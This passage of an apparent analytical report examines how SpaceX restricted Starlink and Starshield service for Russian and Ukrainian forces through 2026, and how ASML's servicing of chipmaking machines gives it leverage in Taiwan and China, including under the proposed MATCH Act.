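Her prediction about command was right. The Russian army kept attacking, and the Conflict Intelligence Team's findings from February support her view over that of the Ukrainian officials who announced a collapse. But "inconvenience" was too mild a word for the effect on drone units. She did expect problems with drone video and mobile groups. The Insider agreed with her about front-line communications in general but made an explicit exception for drones controlled through Starlink. Russia could use mesh networks and glide bombs to make up for some of the drone units' lost strikes, but it could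 not replace the cheap, jam-resistant link that had let a plywood drone chase a lorry far behind the front.

Russia also took longer to replace that link than people on either side had hoped or feared. Stupak estimated that Russia would need about three months, possibly longer, to scale up a solution, and a Ukrainian drone commander estimated six. Nine months after the cut-off, Rassvet still worked only intermittently. It seems fair to say, as Abishev did in March, that "Starlink would never have been necessary" if the older systems had met the army's needs.

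This is the strongest success against a state's army among the cases so far, mainly because the terminals depend on satellites that SpaceX controls. A factory that captures a lathe has everything it needs to cut metal, and its engineers can work on the lock for as long as they like. Russian engineers could take a Starlink terminal apart just as easily, but nothing inside could replace the satellites. They also couldn't evade the block by keeping the terminal offline, as someone with a stolen tractor can, because a terminal is useless without a connection.

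Russia's remaining options were to deceive the operator, attack the satellites or build its own network. Vladimir Solovyov, a presenter on Russian state television, suggested striking the satellites or the factories that make the terminals, but Starlink has more than 10,000 satellites, so destroying a few would achieve little. Building a network is slow even for an experienced space power, and Russia had already missed a launch planned for December 2025. But its network, Rassvet, offers a more permanent solution because no foreign company can refuse Russian terminals access to it, so the February block becomes less useful with each new batch of satellites.

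SpaceX could block the Russian terminals only because Ukraine's army depended on the same satellites and had an interest in registering its terminals. That dependence also gave the company power over Ukraine, as SpaceX's restrictions on Ukrainian drones in October and November 2026 showed.

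## Limits on Ukraine's own use of Starlink and Starshield

SpaceX has just as much power over Ukraine's army as over Russia's, and Ukraine's depends on Starlink far more than Russia's ever did. In 2022 the company refused to provide coverage near Crimea and reportedly switched it off around Kherson during a Ukrainian offensive. In October 2026, someone in the US government or at SpaceX put a speed limit on Starshield, the military version of the service. Unlike Russia, Ukraine did not have to smuggle terminals or hide who was using them, and allied governments, including those of the United States and Poland, paid for much of the service.

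### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

The first public account of the Crimea episode was wrong. In extracts from his biography of Elon Musk, published in September 2023, Walter Isaacson wrote that Ukrainian sea drones packed with explosives had approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol a year earlier, and that Musk had secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. The drones, he wrote, lost their connection and washed ashore harmlessly.

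Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there, so there had been nothing to turn off. He said he had refused an emergency Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol because he thought granting it would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then said that he had misunderstood Musk and that the policy against coverage near Crimea was in place before the attack, though the Ukrainians had not known about it.

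Declining to extend Starlink coverage was less drastic than cutting off an ally in the middle of an attack, but the result was much the same for the drone crews, whose boats stopped responding at a boundary nobody had told them about. Musk also said he would have turned the coverage on if the American president had ordered it. No such order came, so a company executive decided how far a Ukrainian naval operation could go.

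The Kherson episode is more serious, if the reporting is right. Citing three people familiar with the order, Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a senior SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least 100 terminals lost service, and Ukrainian officials and soldiers said drones lost contact and artillery units struggled to aim. An attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed, although Ukraine retook the area that autumn.

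A SpaceX spokesperson called the report of a Starlink shutdown in Kherson inaccurate but did not identify any error, and pointed to an earlier company statement that Starlink was fully committed to serving Ukraine. Both sides do agree that Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea and that Musk refused.

### A military service on commercial satellites

Starshield was partly meant to give the Pentagon communications that the government controlled. In a letter to Musk released by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026), senior Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons wrote that earlier Starlink restrictions near Crimea had shown the risk of relying on a network that "a single corporate executive" could withhold.

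The US government has more control over some parts of Starshield than others. The Pentagon has bought some dedicated satellites, including communications spacecraft for missile warning and a spy satellite network for the National Reconnaissance Office, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But the communications service that Ukraine uses runs over the ordinary Starlink satellites, with heavier encryption. Ukraine gets this service through an agreement with the US government, according to Ravid's *Zelensky says Musk-owned satellite system throttled again* (2026).

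That leaves the Pentagon and SpaceX as possible controllers. As the customer, the Pentagon can presumably tell SpaceX whom to serve and on what terms. SpaceX runs the network, so it would have to carry out any limit, and it could probably impose one without being asked.

Starshield terminals were at first a small part of Ukraine's Starlink supply. Bloomberg reported in late 2024 that a Pentagon contract would add 2,500 of them to an initial 500. Those 3,000 would be 1.5% of the roughly 200,000 Starlink terminals of all kinds that Ukraine had a year later, though the number of Starshield terminals may well have grown since. They have been disproportionately important because they worked on fast drones. Georgy Trishkin, a spaceflight analyst quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026), said that ordinary Starlink stopped working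 on drones flying faster than 160 km/h in 2025, while Starshield kept working on them until 13 October 2026.

Ukrainian forces therefore rely on Starlink mostly for communications and data, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). They use Starshield to steer interceptor drones into Russia's jet-powered attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front.

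### From the October cap to December

On the night of 13 to 14 October, Starshield terminals on moving drones and vehicles began to lose their connection, and Ukraine's forces had received no warning. According to *'We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor'* (Stanciuc, 2026), terminals at first dropped out at speeds anywhere from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. One army corps reported that its pilot lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at 110 to 120 km/h.

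By that evening the connection held at speeds up to about 160 km/h (100 mph) but still failed above that. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, told the Associated Press that SpaceX had fixed the wider outages and left the cap in place. The failures at lower speeds were therefore probably a side effect of introducing the cap in a hurry.

Zelensky said on 17 October that Ukraine had driven vehicles with Starshield terminals into other European countries for speed tests, and that the terminals worked normally there. This is useful evidence, although it comes from one side and he gave no data. If the same terminals fail at 161 km/h in Ukraine but work at that speed across the border, the equipment is sound and the network is applying a geofence, though the test cannot show who set it.

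The cap lasted until 24 October, when Ukraine's monitoring systems recorded stable connections above 400 km/h, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ukraine's Ministry of Defence records the restoration of Starlink/Starshield speed* (2026). Full speed lasted a little over two weeks. On 12 November Zelensky reported new "systematic speed restrictions" along the whole front line and over occupied Ukrainian territory. A Ukrainian official told Ravid that the restrictions had affected 10% of missions on the first day and 50% on the second, and that every mission was failing by the third.

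The claim that every mission failed seems overstated, unless conditions improved afterwards. By 27 November, Ukrainian military sources described a narrower problem. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), a senior member of the military said the speed cap exists only over land Russia holds. Another source said that some strike missions there had lost very large numbers of drones and that commanders had cancelled others. The cap particularly affected the FP-2, a drone that can carry up to 200 kg of explosives and fly up to 700 km.

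The restrictions were still in dispute on 2 December. According to *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026), Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, while Zelensky said a cap over occupied land was still keeping interceptors from catching jet-powered drones.

### Why 160 km/h is too slow

Russia has long attacked Ukrainian cities with propeller-driven Shahed drones. The newer jet-powered Shaheds fly at about 400 km/h. Ukraine tries to destroy them with interceptor drones, which are much cheaper than air defence missiles. A pilot steers each interceptor over the satellite link.

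An interceptor can still accelerate past the 160 km/h cap, but its terminal then loses the network and its pilot loses the video and the controls. Zelensky said Ukraine loses the interceptor when this happens.

An interceptor that stays under the speed cap cannot catch a jet drone from behind. A drone flying at 400 km/h would pull away by 4 km every minute, and a slower one at 300 km/h by more than 2 km. The pilot would have to get in front of the target and hit it as it passes, which allows only one attempt.

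The cap also reduces the area that each crew can defend. Suppose a crew has six minutes between launch and the moment it must reach the target. The distance the interceptor can cover in that time is:

at 160 km/h: 160 × 6/60 = 16 km

at 400 km/h: 400 × 6/60 = 40 km

The area a crew can cover grows with the square of the distance it can reach, so the capped crew covers (16/40)², or 16%, of what it could cover at full speed. Ukraine would need about six times as many crews to defend the same territory. Real interceptions also depend on radar, altitude and the target's course, but a cap at 40% of the target's speed clearly weakens the defence by much more than 60%.

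Nobody has published a count of the drones that got through because of the Starshield speed cap. Shaheen and Coons noted that Russia launched nearly 4,000 aerial attacks while the October restrictions were in force, but many of those would have come anyway, and Ukraine has other defences. RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* quotes Zelensky as saying in November that Russian drones had already hit targets because interceptors were too slow to reach them. His claim is plausible, but he was also trying to get the cap lifted.

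Some of Ukraine's most-used types of attack drone could fly at only half their previous speed, according to Cook, and so spent twice as long within range of Russian air defences. An officer who commanded medium-range strikes told Politico that his unit's operations had stopped. His drones used a mesh network, which helped against Russian jamming, but the whole group was connected to its pilots through a single drone's Starlink terminal and lost contact when that terminal lost its link.

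### Who gave the order?

Musk replied within about a day that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limits on speed or use "are decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS" (the president). On 15 October Reuters reported that the order had come from inside the White House. Two American officials and a Western one said that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed. The three officials did not say who had made the decision. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv had called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon for an explanation and was told it was a White House decision.

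Trump administration officials gave differing accounts of whether the White House had asked for a Starlink slowdown. A senior official told Reuters that the president had never made such a request, but the White House did not respond when asked whether anyone else there had. President Trump said, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that anyone at the White House had ordered a slowdown. *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as adding that it "sort of happened". Rubio later described access to Starlink as a matter for SpaceX, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested that the company could impose limits under its own terms of service. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to the Associated Press report *Ukraine says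 Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (ABC News, 2026).

These statements cannot all be true. If SpaceX acted alone under its terms of service, Musk's account is false and Trump is wrong to doubt that Musk was responsible. If the military decided, Hegseth should have known about it.

The most likely account is the one Zelensky gave on 18 October, that the US government gave the instruction and SpaceX carried it out. It fits what three officials told Reuters and a later CNN report that SpaceX executives and defence officials had privately told some lawmakers the original decision came from the White House. But nearly all of this evidence is anonymous, and SpaceX and the Pentagon both had a reason to blame someone else. A White House order would not clear Musk either. Other reports said he had personally authorised the restrictions, and a source told The Telegraph that he and Trump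 "were both in it". An official may have asked for the limit and Musk may have agreed to it.

There was also a plausible motive. Trump blamed Ukraine's attacks on Russian oil refineries for high fuel prices before the midterm elections, and was pressing Ukraine to stop them. At a meeting in Miami on 9 October, his envoys complained that the strikes had continued despite repeated requests. On 13 October, hours before the first terminals failed, Zelensky told the American broadcaster NPR that Washington had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless the strikes ended. The November restrictions began shortly before two of Trump's envoys met Vladimir Putin at the Kremlin. The timing is suggestive, but diplomatic meetings were so frequent that autumn that almost any date would have fallen close to one.

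A speed cap in Ukraine was a poor way to protect refineries, if that was the aim. Drones bound for refineries already lost their satellite link near the border because of the geofence around Russia, and switched to other methods, including mobile networks and Russian SIM cards. The strikes continued, and in mid-November RBC-Ukraine carried a report that Ukraine had disrupted nine of Russia's largest refineries. The cap could punish Ukraine for attacking refineries, but the drones it disabled were mostly defending Ukrainian cities or hitting Russian forces inside Ukraine.

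### A "technical issue"

In November the argument shifted from who had ordered the limit to whether one existed. Reuters reported on 14 November that SpaceX denied introducing new restrictions or changing its satellite operations. Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, Denys Sienik, said the company had told Kyiv it was a technical issue, but Zelensky did not believe it.

The restriction could have had a technical cause. A network that has just had a speed cap removed must still have the settings for it, and an engineer could restore them to some areas by mistake, which would explain why the limit came back at the same 100 miles per hour. But a mistake would not explain why the fault remained more than two weeks after Ukraine reported it, when SpaceX had repaired the accidental outages of 14 October within a day. By late November the restriction was probably deliberate, or at least someone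 had decided to leave it in place.

A partial limit is much easier to deny than a full shutdown. When SpaceX disconnected Russian terminals in February, their users knew within hours what had happened. In October and November, Ukraine's terminals still worked in trenches, offices and slow vehicles, while drone pilots saw only a frozen picture, which could also have come from Russian jamming, a damaged antenna or a software fault. Ukraine had to collect reports from many units and run tests abroad to show a pattern, and even then outsiders had trouble judging the claim. According to the headline of Vivdych's report, NATO could not tell who was responsible.

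The limit was also easy to reverse, which makes it attractive as a means of pressure. SpaceX did not have to damage equipment or recall terminals, and full service returned in October without anyone in Washington admitting that it had been restricted on purpose. This reversibility also makes the restored service less valuable to Ukraine, because a commander planning next month's operation cannot know whether the drones will work at full speed.

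The cap's new boundary added a political grievance, because slowing drones only over occupied land treated that land differently from the rest of Ukraine. Zelensky argued that imposing restrictions there meant "already partially recognizing" that the territory was not Ukrainian. SpaceX may not have intended any such recognition.

### Musk's charge against Ukraine

On 24 October, the day full speed returned, Musk accused Ukraine's military of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the network in offensive drone strikes "to kill people". He said SpaceX had closed that loophole the week before. He also wrote that the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use".

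Starlink's terms say that it is not designed or intended for use with "offensive or defensive weaponry" (quoted in Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*). Read literally, this excludes an interceptor protecting a power station as well as a drone attacking an ammunition depot. SpaceX has known for years that Ukraine's army uses Starlink on the battlefield, so the terms seem to give the company a reason to restrict the service whenever it chooses.

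Beskrestnov replied that the offence was technically impossible. In ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026), he says that drones on the civilian service were already limited to 70 to 90 km/h in Ukraine and had no connection in Russia. "It's very strange that Elon Musk doesn't know about the restrictions," he wrote. SpaceX introduced these limits in early 2026 to counter Russian drones.

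His reply is convincing about medium- and long-range strikes, which is all he claimed. Ukraine could still have used commercial terminals on slower weapons, such as multirotor bombers and ground robots, which can stay below 70 km/h, but a 160 km/h cap would not have stopped those either. Musk's charge therefore does little to explain the October restrictions, unless some commercial terminals were exempt from the 70 km/h limit, which neither side has mentioned. The charge was also about Starlink, while Ukraine's complaint was about Starshield, a service sold for military use.

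Musk wrote the same day that the Ukrainian front line "would collapse immediately" if Starlink were turned off, and added that this was not a threat. He was probably exaggerating, since Russia's front did not collapse in February, but Ukraine relies on the network much more heavily and would lose much more.

After years of dependable service, Ukraine had come to rely on Starlink for its battlefield communications and then for its drone interception. In February it registered its terminals for the allowlist. Russian units had always known that their smuggled connections might fail. An ally has less reason to keep a backup system ready, so a sudden limit can do more harm to an ally than to an enemy.

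### Political pressure as a workaround

Unlike Russia in February, Ukraine had supporters in the controller's own country. On 15 October nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Tillis Lead Bipartisan Senators in Calling for Department of Defense Inspector* (2026). A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal opened his own inquiry. He gave Hegseth until 5 November to answer and asked SpaceX for a briefing by 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Blumenthal Opens Inquiry Into Ukraine's Starshield Access Limits* (2026). When the cap was lifted, Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and the president.

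Some of the lawmakers' complaints were about American interests. The October letter to the inspector general cited reports that American diplomats and soldiers in Kyiv had struggled to reach their shelters during air raids while the service was disrupted. House members from Silicon Valley worried about sales, arguing in a letter to the White House chief of staff that foreign customers would conclude that American technology was unreliable or subject to arbitrary government interference (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Buyers of the F-35 had raised a similar worry the year before.

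After the restrictions returned, Shaheen and Coons told Musk on 13 November to preserve all records of them, including network logs and his messages with the White House, and to explain by 30 November who had authorised the restrictions. A week later Jim Himes, the Democrat due to become chairman of the House Intelligence Committee in January, warned that Congress could restrict funding for systems SpaceX develops. He wrote that the committee could not fund government systems "that the government will not fully control".

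It is hard to know how seriously SpaceX takes this. Himes may not have the votes to cut its funding, and a cut could hurt the military first because the Pentagon depends on the company's rockets and satellites. Ukraine's supporters may have helped end the October cap, but diplomacy may also have contributed, since Russia had agreed to new talks three days earlier. Those supporters had not managed to get the narrower November restrictions removed by the start of December.

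### The search for other satellites

European governments had begun looking for alternatives well before the cap. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied this. Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, and in March its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said it would have to look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. In October 2026 he publicly asked Musk whether he was "playing politics" with his products again, and told him that his European customers were watching.

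The nearest substitute for Starlink already in orbit is OneWeb, a network of about 650 satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat. Its satellites fly at about 1,200 km, low enough to steer drones without the delay of a geostationary link. Eutelsat's chief executive told Reuters in April 2025 that Germany had been paying for the service in Ukraine for about a year. Fewer than 1,000 terminals were in use, and she hoped to add between 5,000 and 10,000. Even 10,000 would have equalled only 5% of Ukraine's Starlink terminals that autumn. OneWeb also has bulkier terminals and carries much less data than Starlink, so it is better suited to headquarters and government offices than to cheap drones.

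France led a financial rescue of Eutelsat in 2025 and became its largest shareholder. The European Union is also building its own secure network, IRIS², with about 290 satellites. When the EU signed the contract in December 2024, it planned for full service around 2030, so the network could not help Ukraine in the autumn of 2026.

Ukraine extended its use of Starlink in November 2025. Its largest mobile operator, Kyivstar, began using the satellites to send text messages to ordinary phones when Russian strikes knock out the masts. Under daily attack, Ukraine has good reason to use the best service available, even from a supplier it does not fully trust. In December, its options for fast drones over occupied territory were to fly them below the cap, use ground relays that Russia can jam or bomb, or keep asking Washington to lift the cap.

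## ASML's chipmaking machines in Taiwan and China

Chipmakers rely heavily on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print circuits onto chips and supplies parts, software updates and repair engineers for as long as the machines run. ASML can reportedly shut down its most advanced machines in Taiwan remotely if China invades. Several hundred of its older machines are in use in China, and a bill before the US Congress would require American permission to service many of them.

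Printing a circuit this way is called lithography. The machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer, a silicon disc whose coating reacts to the light. The factory etches the pattern into the wafer, adds new material and starts on the next layer, and an advanced chip has dozens of layers. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light its optics can focus:

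line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k depends on the factory's process, and 0.3 is a typical value for difficult layers. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). They are called immersion machines because they keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and the standard model has a numerical aperture of 0.33.

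immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 43 nm

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 12 nm

A factory can get finer lines from a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that Chinese engineers have made advanced chips this way, including Huawei's AI chips. The method costs more and yields fewer working chips. China has no legal alternative, because only ASML makes EUV machines and the Dutch government has blocked their sale to China since 2019.

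### The reported shut-off

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. All its sources were anonymous. According to the Taipei Times version of the story, two people said American officials had spoken privately to the Dutch and Taiwanese governments about the danger. Two others said that when the Dutch government met ASML about the threat, the company reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely.

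An EUV machine is about the size of a city bus, costs more than €200 million and needs regular servicing and updates. Bloomberg's sources said that, as part of this upkeep, ASML could shut a machine off remotely, which would act as a kill switch. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House, the Pentagon and the US Commerce Department did not respond.

The report is plausible. A company that can update a machine's software from another country can probably also stop the machine, and ASML would have taken a serious risk by misleading its own government. But the evidence comes from unnamed people describing private conversations, and nobody has demonstrated the capability in public.

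Nobody has publicly explained how the shut-off works or whether it needs a live connection. If ASML has to send a command to lock the machine, an invader could prevent this by first cutting the factory's link to the Netherlands, and Taiwan's undersea cables would be an obvious early target. If the machine instead needs regular permission from ASML to keep running, cutting the cables would help to stop it.

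It is also unclear whether anyone has tested the shut-off on a working machine, who would give the order, and whether ASML could reverse it. An order that depended on the cables would have to come early, perhaps before anyone was sure an invasion had begun. About 90% of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan, according to a longer version of the Bloomberg story in the Bangkok Post. If the shut-off did permanent damage, a false alarm would be a disaster for the whole industry.

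Some ASML customers with joint service contracts do part of the routine maintenance and have access to their machines' systems. TSMC's engineers might therefore be able to disable a machine without ASML's help, but an occupying army might also force them to restart one.

### Could an invader run the factories?

TSMC had already argued that an invader could not use its factories, even without a kill switch. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN in 2022, although Bloomberg's story dates the interview to September 2023. Liu said an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and help diagnosing faults.

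This dependence would probably stop an occupier from running the factories for long. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. A wafer for an advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, so if the EUV machines lasted four weeks after a takeover, the occupier could finish only the wafers already in about the last third of the process.

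A shut-off on the first day would also deny the occupier most of those wafers, except any that had already had their last EUV exposure. The switch would therefore deny the occupier about a month more of output than withholding parts alone, a modest gain. The gain would be larger if TSMC kept a large stock of spares, because the machines could otherwise run for much longer.

Neither measure would stop Chinese engineers from studying the EUV machines. China has never been able to buy one, and its engineers could learn a great deal about the mirrors and light source even from a disabled machine. TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other company, so an occupier could ruin several by taking them apart and still have others to study.

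The switch seems unlikely to deter an invasion. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, so the factories are at most an added attraction. If every EUV machine in Taiwan stopped, China would still have none, while the United States and its allies would lose their main source of advanced chips. Some Chinese planners might see that as an advantage, though Chinese companies also buy chips from TSMC. The switch could more realistically discourage a plan that relied on capturing the factories intact and running them.

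### An EUV machine in China?

ASML also knows where its machines are because it services them regularly. It relied on this knowledge in June 2026 to respond to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had told its senior executives that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any component "specially designed" for one, to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

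ASML also argued that someone could hardly move a 180-tonne machine, let alone run it, without the company knowing, because it needs constant servicing. American officials told Bloomberg they had indications that the company was not acting in good faith, but they refused to give evidence, citing its sensitivity, and none has become public.

ASML's argument is convincing for a working machine. By May 2024, ASML had shipped just over 200 EUV machines, few enough to check individually. DMG MORI had sold far too many lathes and milling machines to do the same, and some of them reached Russian arms plants through middlemen.

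The argument is weaker for individual parts and for machines that are not running. ASML's engineers would notice a missing machine, but they might not notice that a customer had sold a component it claimed to have scrapped. ASML's statement also covers only what the company itself shipped to China, and a smuggler would have bought from someone else. ASML could answer Lutnick more directly by accounting for every machine.

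### How many machines China has

China bought its DUV machines openly, but published counts differ by a factor of four. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, cites an estimate that Chinese factories had acquired about 343 of ASML's immersion DUV machines by early 2026. About 270 of these were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were newer models, and about 45 were older. The estimate adds up imports over the years, so it includes any machines that have since broken down. It is consistent with IO+'s figure of more than 300 in operation.

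The larger figure comes from ASML's China president, who said in 2023 that the company had installed about 1,400 lithography and measuring machines in China. It therefore includes simpler DUV machines that do not use immersion, and tools that only inspect wafers. The 343 immersion machines, the type Chinese factories need for advanced chips, would be about a quarter of that total, or less if it has grown since.

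### What the MATCH Act would restrict

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in the US Congress on 2 April 2026. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies that make chipmaking equipment a deadline to match American controls on China. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' machines. ASML's exports of immersion machines are only partly restricted at present. The bill explicitly covers all immersion machines, according to van Gerven (2026) in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*.

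The bill also covers machines that China already has. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), defines servicing as any work on equipment or components, "whether in-person or remote". Its examples include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who told a Chinese customer by phone how to clear a fault would therefore be servicing the machine.

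The bill's servicing rules are strictest for "covered facilities". According to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Representative Baumgartner's office, these include factories in China that make advanced chips and all the factories of five Chinese companies: Huawei, the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. In these factories the rules would apply to nearly any tool that contains American technology, so they would affect many of the 1,400 ASML machines as well as the 343 with immersion. Existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run would be exempt.

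The original bill required officials to refuse all servicing licences for these factories. Under pressure, its sponsors dropped the mandatory refusal but kept the licence requirement, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The softer wording appears in a June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). One clause requires officials to review servicing applications "under the same standard". This could mean the same standard in every allied country, or the same presumption of denial that applies to exports. The second reading would bring back much of the original ban.

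The softer version, licensing, might suit Washington better than a ban. Officials could grant or refuse licences as relations with China changed. They could also threaten to withhold the next licence, which they could not do once a ban was in place.

In July, senators included the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips in a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to a newsletter reproduced by Senator Banks's office (2026). Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called their inclusion a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the United States and China. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

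*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve adding the bills to the defence package. Faisal gives the deadline for allies to comply as 150 days, as in the original bill, but the June version allows 240. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and said it could be delayed until 2027 if Congress did not amend it in time.

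### How fast the machines would decline

Supporters of the MATCH Act focus on servicing because a ban on sales alone would come late. CXMT and YMTC have already stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the servicing clause as the bill's critical feature.

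FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says DUV machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them, and that ending this service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. *S.4281 · H.R.8170 · 119th Congress*, an anonymous website about the bill, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that China's immersion machines would degrade significantly within about a year without servicing. IO+ says yields, the share of chips that work, would fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source.

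The estimates may all be roughly right, because a machine can become too inaccurate for advanced chips years before it stops working. Making advanced chips on DUV machines takes many exposures, and the errors compound. Suppose a chip has ten difficult layers, and each exposure succeeds on 99.5% of chips while ASML services the machine but on only 99% after servicing ends. These rates are invented for illustration.

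one exposure per layer: 0.995¹⁰ = 95%, falling to 0.99¹⁰ = 90%

four exposures per layer: 0.995⁴⁰ = 82%, falling to 0.99⁴⁰ = 67%

The same small loss of accuracy lowers the simpler chip's yield by 5 percentage points and the advanced chip's by 15. A factory with this problem might stop making AI processors but continue to make chips for cars and washing machines. That would probably satisfy the bill's supporters, because advanced chips are their main concern.

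### Fouquet's desert

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says that cutting off service would not stop Chinese factories and that ASML would lose control over the machines it has sold. In remarks reported by ifeng's *ASML总裁急了* (2026), he compared export controls to putting someone in a desert, where they will work harder on their own garden if you cut off their food. He also said that other teams would take over at once if ASML stopped servicing its machines.

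Huxiu's account of his remarks adds that Chinese factories would have to learn to maintain the machines themselves and would keep that ability after the policy changed, so ASML would lose its influence for good. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has also argued that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

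Fouquet has a good point about control. While ASML services a machine, it knows where the machine is and roughly what condition it is in, and it can refuse the next visit. After a complete cut-off, ASML gets no new information and has nothing left to withhold. But this influence does little for Washington if nobody uses it, and so far it has not prevented Chinese factories from making Huawei's AI chips on these machines.

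ASML also has a large financial interest in the outcome. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, or 28% of its revenue. The press often reports that the bill could reduce ASML's total revenue by 14% to 15%. IO+ attributes this estimate to Dassen and says it covers a ban on servicing, while Huxiu attributes it to Bank of America and says it covers both sales and servicing.

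Huxiu's description of what the estimate covers fits the other figures better. IO+ puts ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, which is at most about 4% of the company's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. Most of the potential loss must therefore come from new machines that ASML could no longer sell.

### When American engineers left in 2022

The United States has already tried withdrawing some support for chipmaking in China. On 7 October 2022 it barred Americans from supporting the production of advanced chips there without a licence. Within days, the American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research pulled their staff out of YMTC and paused support for machines already installed there. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

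Chinese chipmaking did not collapse. The following year Huawei released a phone to rival the iPhone, with a chip made in China. Bloomberg took the phone apart and reported that the chip's maker had used older ASML machines and tools from two American suppliers, according to the Bangkok Post. YMTC was still stockpiling machines for expansion in 2026.

This partly supports Fouquet. The American rule did not stop ASML's European and Chinese engineers from servicing its lithography machines, so Chinese factories kept the support that the MATCH Act would restrict. SMIC had also made chips of a similar generation before October 2022, so it did not have to develop the process without American help. The factories coped with losing some of their foreign engineers, but that does not show how they would manage without ASML's parts, software and specialists all at once.

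### Who else could repair the machines?

Huxiu reports that Chinese factories already do some routine maintenance themselves but still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the main modules, trace difficult faults and repair or replace components. If ASML had to stop work in China, the factories' own engineers, stocks of parts and independent repair firms could keep some of the machines running. Many of ASML's field engineers in China are Chinese and could presumably join the repair firms, as former partners of Western toolmakers did in Russia.

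Parts would be harder to find. The German company Zeiss makes the lenses for ASML's machines, and a repair firm could not easily copy the lenses. The June version of the bill lists optics, lasers and deep ultraviolet light sources among the components that officials should consider restricting.

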